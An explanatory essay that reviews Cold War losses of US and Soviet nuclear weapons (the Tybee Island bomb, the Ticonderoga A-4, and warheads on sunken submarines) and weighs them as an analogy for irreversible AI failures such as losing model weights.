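# Lost nuclear weapons as an analogy for AI failures that cannot be undone

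## Which nuclear weapons are lost, and why they are compared with AI

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union lost nuclear weapons that they never recovered. A damaged American bomber dropped one into the water off Georgia in 1958. Another was lost in 1965 when the plane carrying it rolled off an aircraft carrier in the western Pacific with the pilot inside. Others are in sunken submarines from both navies. These losses are compared with artificial intelligence because they show that organisations with every reason to be careful still make mistakes that cannot be undone. In AI, such a mistake might be losing control of a trained model. The strength of the comparison depends partly on exactly what was lost, and the commonly cited numbers are a poor guide to that.

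The US military calls a serious accident with a nuclear weapon a "broken arrow", provided it creates no risk of nuclear war. The Navy's 1978 definition, reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), covers a detonation or possible detonation, a fire, radioactive contamination, a public hazard, and the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or component. Loss includes jettisoning, where a crew drops a bomb on purpose to save the aircraft. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, however, the journalist who wrote the accident history *Command and Control* uses a different code word, "Empty Quiver", for a lost weapon.

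The danger of a lost bomb depends mostly on its core. A typical fission bomb detonates high explosive around plutonium or highly enriched uranium, compressing it until a runaway chain reaction begins. In many early American bombs, the core was in a removable nuclear capsule that crews could carry in a separate case or leave behind. The Department of Defense's official accident list, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, describes this separation as standard procedure during most operations. A bomb without its capsule still held natural uranium but could not produce a nuclear explosion. Its high explosive could still wreck a house. In March 1958, a B-47 bomber accidentally released a bomb without its capsule over South Carolina. According to the Center for Defense Information, the high explosive left a crater 60 to 70 feet across and slightly injured Walter Gregg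 and five members of his family.

Later designs, usually called sealed-pit weapons, have the core built in. Schlosser attributes the change to the military's desire for a weapon that always works when ordered and never goes off otherwise, and to the time it takes to fit a capsule. A lost bomb from the capsule era may therefore be a casing with explosive and natural uranium inside but no core, while a lost sealed-pit weapon is always complete.

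The AI counterpart of a lost bomb is a computer file containing the model weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights), and others guard them. "Losing" guarded weights normally means that somebody else has a copy while the developer still has the original, so the comparison with a bomb on the seabed is awkward.

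### The official 32

The Pentagon's count of nuclear weapons accidents has grown. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014), which draws on years of records requests, puts the first public list, in 1968, at 17 accidents and the 1977 version at 27, though the Department of Defense's figure for 1977 is 26. In September 1980, a repairman in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket down the silo of a Titan II missile. It punctured a fuel tank, and the explosion hours later killed one man. According to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), that accident prompted the department to prepare the present list. Researchers from the Defense and Energy departments reviewed the available records that December and January and counted 32 accidents.

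Five of the 32 entries are not marked as previously released, and three of those five are Navy losses that left weapons in the sea: a patrol plane in 1959, the carrier accident in 1965, and a spring 1968 loss whose entry read only "Details remain classified." The Department of Energy (2006) reproduces the list in a declassification guide and identifies the 1968 loss as the submarine Scorpion. The government declassified that entry in 1993.

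The total also depends on which events the compilers counted. They applied the definitions of 1980 to events from as far back as 1950, and so dropped two events from the 1968 list. In one of these, a warhead came off a Terrier missile, fell about eight feet and was dented, which the compilers called a "significant incident". They described their list, which ends in 1980, as complete to the best of their knowledge, but acknowledged that the services had reported unevenly in the early years.

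Schlosser calls the figure "completely arbitrary". He reckons that 16 of the 32 events could not have ended in a nuclear explosion, because the bomb was not fully assembled or no nuclear material was involved. Yet the list omits other events that might have. In January 1961, at the Lakenheath air base in England, a fighter accidentally dropped its fuel tanks as the pilot started the engines. The fuel caught fire, and flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the plane before firefighters put them out. The American and British governments both denied that it had happened.

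His main evidence is the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a 225-page document, apparently from October 1967, which he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. By his description, it lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents in ten years. The agency wrote it for commanders and others responsible for the weapons, but Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, the leading safety engineers at Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, had never seen it until he showed it to them.

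Schlosser grants that many of the thousand are trivial, and Maggelet and Oskins probably provide a more useful figure. Using a 1957 definition that includes "major mechanical damage" to a weapon, they count about 66 American accidents. They also correct errors in the official list, which records a B-36 bomber abandoned by its crew in 1950 as crashing on Vancouver Island. The plane flew another 200 miles and hit a mountain in mainland British Columbia. The Energy Department's 2005 guide still gives Vancouver Island as the crash site.

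All this casts more doubt on the figure of 32 than on any count of missing weapons, because the cases Schlosser adds are mostly fires and accidentally charged firing circuits, in which no weapon was lost. Maggelet and Oskins do list a Mark 15 bomb that a Navy A3D aircraft jettisoned in July 1957, but they don't say what became of it.

### Six missing weapons, or eight, or eleven

The official list gives no total for weapons never recovered. The usual figure is six, as in Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows*. Task & Purpose's *The US military is still missing 6 nuclear weapons* shows one way to reach that count, though the figure may not have originated that way. The table compares the article's selection of weapons with the official entries.

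| Accident | What stayed missing | Fissile core with it? | Among the six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1950, off British Columbia | One bomb, whose explosive went off on impact | No | No |
| November 1950, at sea | One bomb, whose explosive went off | No | No |
| March 1956, Mediterranean | Two capsules | Capsules only, no bomb | No |
| July 1957, Atlantic | Two bombs | No | Yes, as two |
| February 1958, off Georgia | One bomb | No, by the official entry | Yes |
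| September 1959, Pacific | One anti-submarine weapon | No | Yes |
| January 1961, North Carolina | Part of one bomb | Not stated; the part contained uranium | Yes |
| December 1965, Pacific | One bomb | Yes | Yes |
| Spring 1968, Atlantic (Scorpion) | Two torpedo warheads | Yes | No |

Only one of the six, the 1965 bomb, could have produced a nuclear explosion when it was lost. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told Task & Purpose that its core was not removable.

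It is unclear what rule determines which weapons count among the six. Task & Purpose leaves out the Scorpion's torpedoes because the government knows where the wreck is, but it includes the 1961 North Carolina bomb even though the Air Force knows which field holds the missing part. The Air Force dug there to a depth of 50 feet, gave up, and bought an easement so that nobody can dig without permission.

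Other ways of counting give different totals. Mental Floss's *8 Nuclear Weapons the U.S. Has Lost* reaches eight by counting the two capsules of 1956 as weapons. A San José State University table lists ten "intact bombs", wrongly including two aboard the 1956 aircraft. Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, from a cost study completed in 1998, gives eleven without itemising them. Eleven is plausible, since the six, the two bombs of 1950 and the Scorpion's two warheads already make ten.

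The 1956 aircraft best shows the effect of the counting rules. On March 10 a B-47 left MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, one of four flying non-stop to a base overseas. It refuelled once in the air without trouble, then descended into solid cloud over the Mediterranean to meet a second tanker at 14,000 feet but never made contact. An extensive search found no trace of the aircraft or its crew. The plane was carrying two nuclear capsules in their cases but no bomb.

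The loss of the two cores in their carrying cases adds nothing to a count of lost bombs, but it is still a broken arrow, because the official definition includes the loss of a radioactive component. By another reasonable standard, it is worse than most of the losses on the list of six. The Energy Department's guide says the most certain way to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons is to deny access to fissile material, which these cores contained. The usual count leaves them out even though it includes bomb casings that had no cores. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) was more careful than most, reporting that the United States had lost "several nuclear devices" and listing the two cores separately.

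Records could get even the location of a loss wrong. The 1981 list, as reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, had the Navy patrol plane of 1959 ditching in Puget Sound, an inlet in Washington state. A correction dated January 1982 moved the crash to the Pacific, about 100 miles west of the coast, but San José State's table still lists it in Puget Sound.

### Two arguments about AI

According to the official list, the Air Force considered the Georgia bomb "irretrievably lost". An irretrievable object is one its owner cannot get back, while irreversible harm is damage that nobody can undo. Either often occurs without the other. In August 1950 a B-29 carrying a bomb crashed on take-off in California, and the bomb's high explosive went off in the fire. The crash and the blast killed nineteen people, which was irreversible harm even though nobody had lost track of the bomb. The two bombs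 dropped in the Atlantic in 1957 were never found, but they are not known to have harmed anyone. "Irretrievable" is also a judgement made at a particular time, because better technology may later make an "unrecoverable" item recoverable, according to the Energy Department's guide.

Writers on AI often draw on nuclear history but seldom on lost weapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the usual comparisons with superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at every kind of thinking: the Manhattan Project, the short American monopoly on the bomb, and the theory of deterrence. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, begins with an accident, the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, with fallout that caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. They failed to predict what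 the device would do, but no weapon was lost.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closer in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He writes that a model is just a large file of numbers on a server, and he asks readers to imagine the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb built at Los Alamos. He expects a leak of key AI secrets to be irreversible, and he rates AI companies' security as not much better than a random startup's. His argument includes both themes of the lost-weapons comparison. However, his evidence comes from espionage, which gives an enemy a copy, and that is very different from losing a bomb that nobody then has.

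Schlosser says in the interview that a technology becomes more dangerous the safer people assume it is. That lesson would apply easily enough to AI, but it too is mainly about bombs going off. A limited search found no writer who bases a developed argument about AI on the lost warheads in particular, so the two arguments below are reconstructions of what such a writer would have to say.

The irreversibility argument starts from the fact that armed forces with divers, sonar and a strong motive could not recover certain bombs. A stolen or published AI model would be at least as hard to recover, since a file can be copied. Where nobody can correct a mistake afterwards, safety depends on prevention that works the first time. The argument is weakest where it moves from "irretrievable" to "irreversible harm", because the fact that a bomb is still missing does not show that it will do damage.

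The competence argument is that AI companies should expect to lose model weights sooner or later, because even military units with strict discipline lost some nuclear weapons. AI companies are less disciplined, and model weights are far easier to steal.

The strength of this argument depends on how often weapons were lost, not only on the fact that some were. Brookings puts American production from 1945 to 1990 at more than 70,000 warheads and bombs. Six missing weapons would be about one in 12,000, and eleven would be about one in 6,400. Kristensen calls the American record "pretty impressive" beside the Soviet one. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that a single stolen copy of a model may be enough to cause a failure that cannot be undone, but that answer depends much more on how easily files spread than on the Air Force's record.

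The argument also treats two kinds of failure as one. The first is an accident that people know about when it happens. The crew that dropped two bombs into the Atlantic in 1957 knew what it had dropped and roughly where. The second is a failure of inventory control, which means knowing at all times how many dangerous items exist, where each one is and who holds it. In the clearest American example, no weapon was lost. A B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007 with six nuclear-armed missiles that its crew did not know were aboard, and Kristensen says the Air Force did not know where the missiles were for a day and a half. A company that failed to notice someone copying its model weights would be repeating the second kind of failure.

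## Two bombs lost from aircraft: Tybee Island in 1958 and the Ticonderoga in 1965

Witnesses to both losses, one off Georgia and the other near Japan, knew within seconds what had gone into the water. Neither loss was a failure of inventory control. The cases differ in what the bomb contained, how hard anyone searched for it, and what its owner told others.

### The collision off Georgia

In the early hours of February 5, 1958, a B-47 bomber from Homestead Air Force Base in Florida was flying a simulated combat mission, carrying a Mark 15 hydrogen bomb that was 12 feet long and weighed about 7,600 pounds. An F-86 fighter that was not part of the mission hit the bomber. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the fighter's pilot, Lieutenant Clarence Stewart, did not see the B-47 on his radar and descended into it. The impact tore off the fighter's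 left wing and damaged the bomber's tanks. Stewart ejected and landed in a swamp.

Colonel Howard Richardson, the pilot, tried three times to land the damaged bomber at Hunter Air Force Base near Savannah but could not slow it enough to be sure of a safe landing. A crash might have set off the bomb's high explosive on the base. With permission from the ground, the crew jettisoned the bomb over Wassaw Sound, near Tybee Island, from about 7,200 feet at about 200 knots. They saw no explosion, and Richardson then landed safely.

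The search began the next day. An Air Force bomb-disposal squadron and about 100 Navy personnel covered three square miles, in water 8 to 40 feet deep, using hand-held sonar and cables dragged along the bottom. They found nothing in more than nine weeks, and on April 16 the Air Force declared the bomb irretrievably lost. These details come from the fullest official account, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons and Counterproliferation Agency's *Air Force Search & Recovery Assessment of the 1958 Savannah, GA B-47 Accident* (2001).

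The 2001 account conflicts with other official records on basic points. The Pentagon's 1981 accident list gives the time of the collision as 3:30 a.m., while the 2001 account gives it as about 2:00. The Pentagon wrote in the list's introduction that nuclear weapons are never carried on training flights, but the Air Force agency said that training with bombs that had no capsule was common practice.

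The records of the bomb's position are worse. An earlier Pentagon narrative, quoted by the Center for Defense Information, gave a best estimate of the impact point with coordinates to a tenth of a second, or about ten feet. The 1981 entry lists the precise point as unknown. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's classified 1967 list put the bomb in 100 feet of water, far deeper than anywhere the divers searched. That figure may be a clerk's round number, but if it is correct, they searched in the wrong place.

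### The 2001 assessment

In August 2000 a Georgia congressman, Jack Kingston, asked the Air Force to review the accident after constituents and the press raised questions. The Air Force consulted the Navy, the Energy Department, the Army Corps of Engineers and a local oceanographic institute, but nobody searched for the bomb. Engineers from the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories calculated how it would have fallen through the air and water, how the impact would have affected its casing, and how far it would have sunk into the seabed. They concluded that it probably lies nose-down, with its tail 5 to 15 feet below the seabed. They expected the casing to be pitted but sound, and the explosive to be somewhat less sensitive than when new but still able to go off.

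The engineers called these results "reasonable estimates", and they depend on the assumption that the bomb did not explode when it hit the water. If it did explode, the pieces scattered and there is nothing to find. The assumption seems fair, because Richardson's crew reported nothing like the bright flash, sound and shock wave that followed the impact of a bomb dropped by a B-36 off British Columbia in 1950. But the burial depth is still the output of a model, and people often report it as a discovery. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, for example, says a 2001 hydrographic survey "revealed" the bomb under 5 to 15 feet of silt.

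The Navy's Supervisor of Salvage then considered how a new search might work. Ordinary side-scan sonar would be useless for a buried object, and a magnetometer would work poorly because the bomb contains little iron or steel. The remaining option was a sub-bottom profiler, which uses low-frequency sound to image what lies under the seabed but covers only a narrow strip on each pass.

The agency put the cost of such a search at $10,000 a day, with 12 days needed for each square mile. If the bomb lay somewhere within a single square mile, the scan would cost $120,000. The agency thought the area could easily be as large as 20 square miles, which would take 240 days and cost $2.4 million. (Its own cost table stops slightly short of that, at 220 days and $2.2 million.)

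A modest error in the position is enough to increase the area from one square mile to 20, because the area grows with the square of the error. A circle of one square mile has a radius of a little under 0.6 miles, and one of 20 square miles has a radius of about 2.5 miles. A bomber flying at 200 knots covers the difference in about half a minute.

Scanning is also the cheaper part of the search. The profiler would pick up many buried objects, and identifying them would require core samples at $50,000 each. The agency allowed for 25 to 100 samples, or $1.25 million to $5 million. It estimated that recovering a bomb from a known position would take 30 days and cost $150,000. With environmental reviews and preparations for disposal, the whole operation would cost at least $5 million, not counting the Energy Department's bill for taking the bomb apart. Even then, the Supervisor of Salvage rated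 the chance of finding the bomb as very low.

The agency was at least as worried about the damage a search might do as about the five million dollars, which is not much for the US military. Divers or dredgers could set off the explosive by disturbing it, though the blast and debris would stay within 1,000 feet. A layer of clay under the sound protects the aquifer that supplies most of coastal Georgia's fresh water. If a dredge broke through the clay, seawater would get in, and the pumping at Savannah would draw it towards the city. If nobody disturbs the bomb, the main risk is that metal leaches into the mud within a few feet of it. Even hurricanes typically disturb only the top two or three feet of seabed.

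The agency therefore advised leaving the bomb where it is, though it acknowledged that doubts about the bomb would continue. It also asked, "Once a search operation is initiated, will it be possible to stop it?"

"Irretrievable" here means something like "not worth the cost and danger of retrieving". The United States has accepted that cost and danger at least once. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares in Spain, and one bomb fell into the sea. The Navy recovered it 80 days later, after a search that the Center for Defense Information describes as extraordinarily expensive. Two of the other bombs had scattered radioactive material over an ally's farmland, so the pressure to find the last one was much greater than it ever was in Georgia.

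Derek Duke, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, later offered to locate the bomb. He had spent five years searching for it privately and reported unusual radiation readings in one part of the sound. *Interagency team checking for H-Bomb lost in 1958* (Garamone, 2004) describes how a 20-person government team met Duke on September 29, 2004, and went out the next day in four boats to take water and soil samples. Nine months later, the Air Force reported that the team had checked an area the size of four football fields and traced the radiation to natural elements in the sediment, according to *Air Force: No Sign of Sunken U.S. Nuke*, an Associated Press story carried by Fox News. "We don't know where to look for it," said Billy Mullins, the Air Force adviser who led the search.

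### Was there a core in the Georgia bomb?

The advice to leave the bomb alone depends on its having no nuclear capsule, which not everyone accepts. In 1966 W. J. Howard, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the bomb was a complete weapon, including the capsule. His testimony became public in 1994, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation still treats the matter as unsettled.

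The dispute depends partly on which version of the Mark 15 the aircraft was carrying. The Mod 0 had a removable capsule, and the Mod 2 had its core sealed in. According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons and Counterproliferation Agency, this bomb had only one maintenance visit that could have included a conversion, in July 1956. The conversion kits were not ready until December 1957, and conversions did not start until March 1958, a month after the accident. The Defense Atomic Support Agency also recorded the bomb as a Mod 0 in 1967, in a secret document that was not meant to reassure the public.

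That shows only that the capsule was removable. The evidence that the bomb carried no capsule is a custody receipt for its transfer from the Atomic Energy Commission to the Air Force, dated February 4, 1958, the day before the collision. According to the receipt, as quoted in *Nuclear Bomb Dropped in Georgia*, a collection of documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, the commission did not "allow any active capsule to be inserted into it at any time". Richardson told *Time* that he had been briefed that there was no capsule on board, though he did not inspect the bomb.

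The capsule was very probably not in the bomb. The receipt records the terms of a loan, not what was inside the casing that night, but it dates from the day before the flight and fits the production records, while Howard was describing the accident eight years later. Nobody can inspect the bomb to confirm this, which is one reason the argument has lasted.

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, estimated the risk of a nuclear yield from a one-point detonation. In such a detonation, the high explosive goes off from a single spot, as it might in a crash, instead of all around the core at once. The estimate appears in the command's history for the first half of 1958, which covers three other B-47 crashes but not the Georgia collision. With the capsule inserted, a one-point detonation had a 15 percent chance of producing a nuclear yield of up to 40,000 pounds, or 20 tons. That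 is about a hundred times the weight of the explosive in the bomb, but far below the design yield of up to 3.8 million tons. The 15 percent applies only if the explosive went off, which it apparently did not in this case.

The same history quotes a January 1958 safety review of the sealed-pit weapons that were about to arrive. The reviewers put the chance of a nuclear detonation at one in five hundred if a crew jettisoned one with its safety pins removed. According to the 2001 assessment, Richardson's crew got permission to drop their bomb because it could not produce a nuclear explosion. So the accident was tolerable because somebody had decided before take-off to fly without a core. That was no longer possible with the sealed-pit weapons, which first reached the Air Force that June, because their cores could not be removed before a flight.

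### The aircraft that rolled off the Ticonderoga

The bomb the Navy lost in 1965 was complete. On December 1 the aircraft carrier Ticonderoga finished a period of strikes in the Vietnam War and set off for Yokosuka, Japan. In the Nautilus Institute's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella*, Hans Kristensen used declassified records to reconstruct what followed. During a nuclear loading exercise on December 5, the crew loaded a B43 hydrogen bomb onto an A-4 attack jet and rolled the jet onto an elevator that lifts aircraft to the flight deck. The brakes failed, for reasons that remain unclear, and the jet went over the side with its pilot, Lieutenant D. M. Webster, strapped into his seat. It sank in about 16,000 feet of water. The Navy never recovered the pilot, the aircraft or the bomb, which had a yield of up to one megaton.

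The carrier reached Yokosuka two days later with its other nuclear weapons still aboard. The United States did not tell Japan about the accident. It did tell Congress, at least in confidence. Howard's 1966 testimony also covered this loss and gave the depth as 2,700 fathoms, or 16,200 feet.

The public learned of the accident from a three-sentence entry in the 1981 list. The entry did not name the ship, and it placed the accident "more than 500 miles from land", which was badly wrong. The Pentagon had explained in the list's introduction that "diplomatic considerations" prevented it from giving the locations of most overseas accidents, so it could have left this location out on the same grounds.

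The correction came from William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington research group, and Joshua Handler of Greenpeace, who were compiling a study of naval accidents. They used the Freedom of Information Act to get the ship's logs, which showed that the Ticonderoga was about 70 miles from the nearest Japanese island. Newsweek first reported the story in May 1989, in *Classified Top Secret*. On May 8 the Pentagon confirmed the loss and said it happened about 80 miles from the Ryukyu Islands, the chain that includes Okinawa, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. Confirms '65 Loss of H-Bomb Near Japanese Islands* (1989).

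Published distances still vary, mostly because writers measure from different places. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Lost H-Bomb Leaked Radioactivity but Is Harmless, U.S. Tells Japan* puts the bomb about 70 miles from Okinawa. That is the distance to the nearest island, and Okinawa itself is much farther away.

| Who gave the distance | Miles | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list, 1981 | More than 500 | "Land" |
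| Japanese officials in 1989, recalling the 1981 list | 500 | The Asian mainland |
| Pentagon, May 1989 | About 80 | The Ryukyu Islands |
| Arkin and Handler, from the ship's logs | 70 | The nearest Japanese island |
| Newsweek, from the same study | 200 | Okinawa |
| Los Angeles Times | About 70 | Okinawa |
| Kristensen | 80 | Okinawa |

The second row is puzzling because a Foreign Ministry official told Deseret News that the 1981 report had put the accident 500 miles from the Asian mainland, while the printed entry reads "from land", which includes islands. The official's version could well be accurate, since the Ryukyus are a long way from the Chinese coast. The Japanese government may have received a differently worded version, or its officials may have misremembered. Either way, nobody who read the 1981 entry could have guessed that the bomb was near inhabited islands.

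### Japan's reaction

The story led most Japanese newspapers. It caused particular anger in Okinawa, which was under American control at the time of the accident and still had 35,000 American troops in 1989. At first a Foreign Ministry official said that Japan had no plans to investigate. Within a week the ministry had appointed experts to review the American account, and Foreign Minister Sosuke Uno told a parliamentary committee that Japan accepted that account but needed an investigation to calm public fears.

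According to the Los Angeles Times, the Defense Department told Japan in a four-paragraph account that water pressure had broken the bomb open as it sank, and that nuclear material had leaked out, settled quickly on the sea floor and done no environmental harm. Nobody had recovered the bomb, so this was presumably a calculation, like the burial depth at Tybee. It may well be correct, but people in Okinawa were unlikely to accept it from the department that had published the 500-mile figure.

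The department did not tell Japan whether the carrier had been taking nuclear weapons into a Japanese port, probably the most sensitive question. Japan's stated policy barred nuclear weapons from its territory, and the United States would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried them. But according to Rabson's *Six Decades of US-Japanese Government Collusion in Bringing Nuclear Weapons to Japan* (2021), in April 1963 Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira had privately agreed with the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, that nuclear-armed warships could pass through Japanese ports and waters. An honest account of the accident would have revealed that the Ticonderoga was carrying hydrogen bombs when it was two days from Yokosuka.

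Reischauer revealed the arrangement in May 1981, and the outcry nearly brought down the Japanese government. The Pentagon's list reached the press the same month. Its compilers had finished their research in January, so the entry was probably not a response to Reischauer, but the reason for keeping the location vague was the same. The records don't show who chose the words "500 miles from land", or whether that person knew they were false.

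In the analogy with AI, the Tybee Island bomb is an example of a permanent loss that was not a catastrophe. The Air Force knew about the loss at once and later judged it safer to leave the bomb alone.

The more useful part of the Ticonderoga case is that the Navy knew where the bomb was from the start, but the public didn't learn for 23 years. Correcting the public account in 1989 depended on two outside researchers and a law that let them request the ship's logs. A company that lost control of its model weights could also know at once and have strong reasons to describe the loss misleadingly, which is part of the case for requiring AI companies to report such losses.

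## Warheads on sunken submarines: Thresher, Scorpion and the Soviet boats

Most of the complete nuclear weapons on the seabed sank in submarines rather than aircraft. Six wrecks are relevant, two American and four Soviet. Most of their positions are known, but what weapons they carried is much less certain, and the count for one boat could change the world total by 30 warheads or more.

The dates and depths below come mainly from two official records. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), written for the US Navy, covers the American boats. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Inventory of Radioactive Material Resulting from Historical Dumping, Accidents and Losses*, compiled in 2015 from what governments reported, covers all six boats.

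| Submarine | Sank | Depth in feet | Wreck located? | Nuclear weapons aboard | Radioactivity near the wreck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher (US) | April 1963 | 8,500 | Yes | Very probably none | Traces from the reactor's cooling system |
| K-129 (Soviet) | March 1968 | 16,500 | Yes, by the United States | Three missiles, two torpedoes | No survey listed |
| Scorpion (US) | May 1968 | Over 10,000 | Yes | Two torpedoes | Traces from the cooling system, none from the weapons |
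| K-8 (Soviet) | April 1970 | About 13,000 | Position estimated | Some, number not given | No survey listed |
| K-219 (Soviet) | October 1986 | About 18,000 | Yes | Disputed, perhaps 30 or more warheads | No survey listed |
| Komsomolets (Soviet) | April 1989 | 5,510 | Yes | Two torpedoes | Leakage from the reactor, none from the weapons |

### Thresher and Scorpion

Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, with everyone on board. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, she was making a deep test dive after nine months of repairs and modifications in a shipyard. A submarine on such a trial has little use for nuclear weapons, and the official records list none on board. Mueller and colleagues report two nuclear torpedoes on Scorpion but mention only a reactor on Thresher, as does the IAEA. The Pentagon's list of 32 accidents does not include Thresher, although its compilers included Scorpion at a time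 when they could not describe what had happened.

None of this is an explicit denial that Thresher carried nuclear weapons. The IAEA's table lists only a reactor for her, but it does the same for Komsomolets, whose two warheads the agency describes elsewhere in the same document. 19FortyFive, quoting the Naval Institute, dates the nuclear anti-submarine rocket intended for Thresher's torpedo tubes to 1965, two years after she sank, but that rules out only one type of weapon. Still, all the evidence suggests that Thresher sank with a reactor and no nuclear warheads, so any list of lost warheads that includes her is almost certainly mistaken.

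Scorpion sank on May 22, 1968, about 400 miles southwest of the Azores, with 99 men aboard. The Navy found the wreck after a five-month search and photographed it from a deep-diving craft, according to EBSCO's *Scorpion Disappearance (ship)*, but the photographs did not show why it sank. Nobody has recovered the submarine's torpedoes.

The Navy returned to take samples in 1979, 1986 and 1998. In 1998 the most radioactive sediment at either American wreck contained 2.02 picocuries of cobalt-60 per gram, less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity in the same mud. Cobalt-60 forms when metal worn from the pipes passes through a reactor, so its presence shows that cooling water escaped, but it doesn't indicate the state of the weapons.

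To check whether the warheads had leaked, the Navy tested the 1986 and 1998 samples for plutonium. Fallout from nuclear tests has left plutonium across the ocean floor, so finding some would not by itself show a leak. The analysts looked at the mix of plutonium isotopes as well as the total amount, and both were typical of fallout. That is good evidence that the warheads had not leaked by 1998. Mueller and colleagues, writing in 2026, cite nothing more recent.

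### K-129 and the CIA

The Soviet Navy lost K-129, a diesel submarine with 98 men aboard, after she sailed from Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, to patrol the Pacific northeast of Hawaii. The Soviets searched extensively but gave up without finding her. The United States then found the wreck 16,500 feet down, according to a CIA account quoted by National Security Journal.

The CIA's *Project AZORIAN* describes the agency's secret six-year effort to raise the Soviet submarine K-129. The agency used a purpose-built ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, which the public believed was for deep-sea mining. The naval writer Norman Polmar told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the Soviets watched the recovery "with no idea what was happening".

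The lift began on August 1, 1974, and two-thirds of the submarine broke off and fell back to the seabed. The CIA recovered two nuclear torpedoes and the bodies of six crewmen but none of the ballistic missiles it wanted, according to HuffPost's *Voyage to the Bottom of the Sea*, which shares its text with an account by ADST (2016), a group that records diplomats' memories. The CIA planned a second attempt, then dropped it because only small fragments were left.

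The CIA wrote an in-house history of the project, probably in 1978, and the National Security Archive's *Project Azorian* presents the significantly redacted version that the agency eventually released. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub*, the history does not establish what the ship brought up, though Russian officials later concluded that it had recovered at least two nuclear torpedoes.

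The IAEA lists two nuclear warheads on K-129 and marks them as recovered. This entry fits the torpedoes but leaves out the three missiles, which the CIA and the National Security Archive describe as nuclear-armed. Their warheads are presumably still in the Pacific, so anyone who relies on the IAEA's inventory will miss them.

K-129 also shows that deep water does not always put a weapon out of reach. The IAEA says most of the sunken nuclear submarines have not been recovered because they lie more than 1,500 metres (about 4,900 feet) down. Yet the CIA raised part of the 1,750-ton K-129 from more than three times that depth, in a project that probably cost more than $1.5 billion in today's money. Scorpion's torpedoes are in shallower water than K-129 was, and the Navy has known where the wreck is since 1968. It could probably reach them if it wanted them as badly as the CIA wanted a Soviet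 missile. As with the Georgia bomb, the torpedoes are "irretrievable" partly because their owner has no good reason to pay for a recovery.

A rival may have a much better reason than the owner to recover a lost weapon. Once the two torpedoes had sunk, they were worth little to the Soviet Navy as weapons, but an adversary that had never seen inside one could still learn from them. Their recovery is the closest any of the lost weapons came to being stolen, and the Soviet Navy could not prevent it because it had stopped searching.

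### K-8, K-219 and Komsomolets

K-8 sank in the Bay of Biscay in April 1970 with two reactors aboard. The IAEA records that it also carried nuclear warheads, but not how many, and lists no monitoring of the wreck.

K-219 is the most important of the six for any count of warheads. She was a ballistic missile submarine of the type NATO called Yankee. In October 1986 an explosion in one of her missile tubes started a fire, and she sank three days later in the Atlantic, east of Bermuda. *Declassified*, the Federation of American Scientists' history of American nuclear weapons at sea, gives another Yankee boat a probable load of 16 missiles and 32 warheads. K-219 is usually said to have had 15 missiles, and so 30 warheads, because one tube was out of use. A full load of missiles plus two nuclear torpedoes would give 34 warheads, another common figure.

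The IAEA lists only the submarine's reactors. Given the Komsomolets entry, that omission is only weak evidence that the submarine carried no warheads, and it would be very odd for a missile submarine to be on patrol without any.

It is also often said that a Soviet expedition visited the wreck in 1988 and found missile hatches open and missiles gone, but no published survey confirms this. If it is true, the sinking or the impact most likely threw the missiles out, since secretly removing them from 18,000 feet would have been harder than the lift that the CIA failed to complete. In that case the warheads are scattered around the wreck, and their exact positions are unknown even though the submarine has been located.

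Komsomolets is the best studied of the Soviet wrecks. It sank after a fire on April 7, 1989, in the Norwegian Sea, near some of the world's most productive fishing grounds. Its two plutonium warheads are on torpedoes in the bow, where the outer hull and the inner pressure hull are badly damaged. In the 1990s, Russian expeditions covered the large holes with titanium plates. The plates reduce the flow of water through the torpedo compartment, so that less plutonium will wash out as the warheads continue to corrode.

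In 2019 Norwegian scientists examined the wreck with a remote-controlled vehicle. Justin Gwynn, Hilde Elise Heldal and their colleagues published the full analysis in March 2026, and Physics World reports that samples taken near the torpedo compartment showed no sign of plutonium from the warheads. The reactor is in worse condition. It releases radioactive material intermittently through a ventilation pipe, and the team concluded from the ratio of plutonium to uranium in the samples that the fuel is corroding.

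The highest reading, from inside the pipe system, was about 800 becquerels per litre of seawater, compared with roughly 0.001 in the Norwegian Sea generally, according to The Barents Observer's *37 years on, no signs of leakage from plutonium warheads*. That is 800,000 times the normal level, but the sea dilutes the releases so quickly that the Norwegians found little build-up around the wreck after more than 30 years. A separate Russian study in 2026 also found only background levels of plutonium in the sediment.

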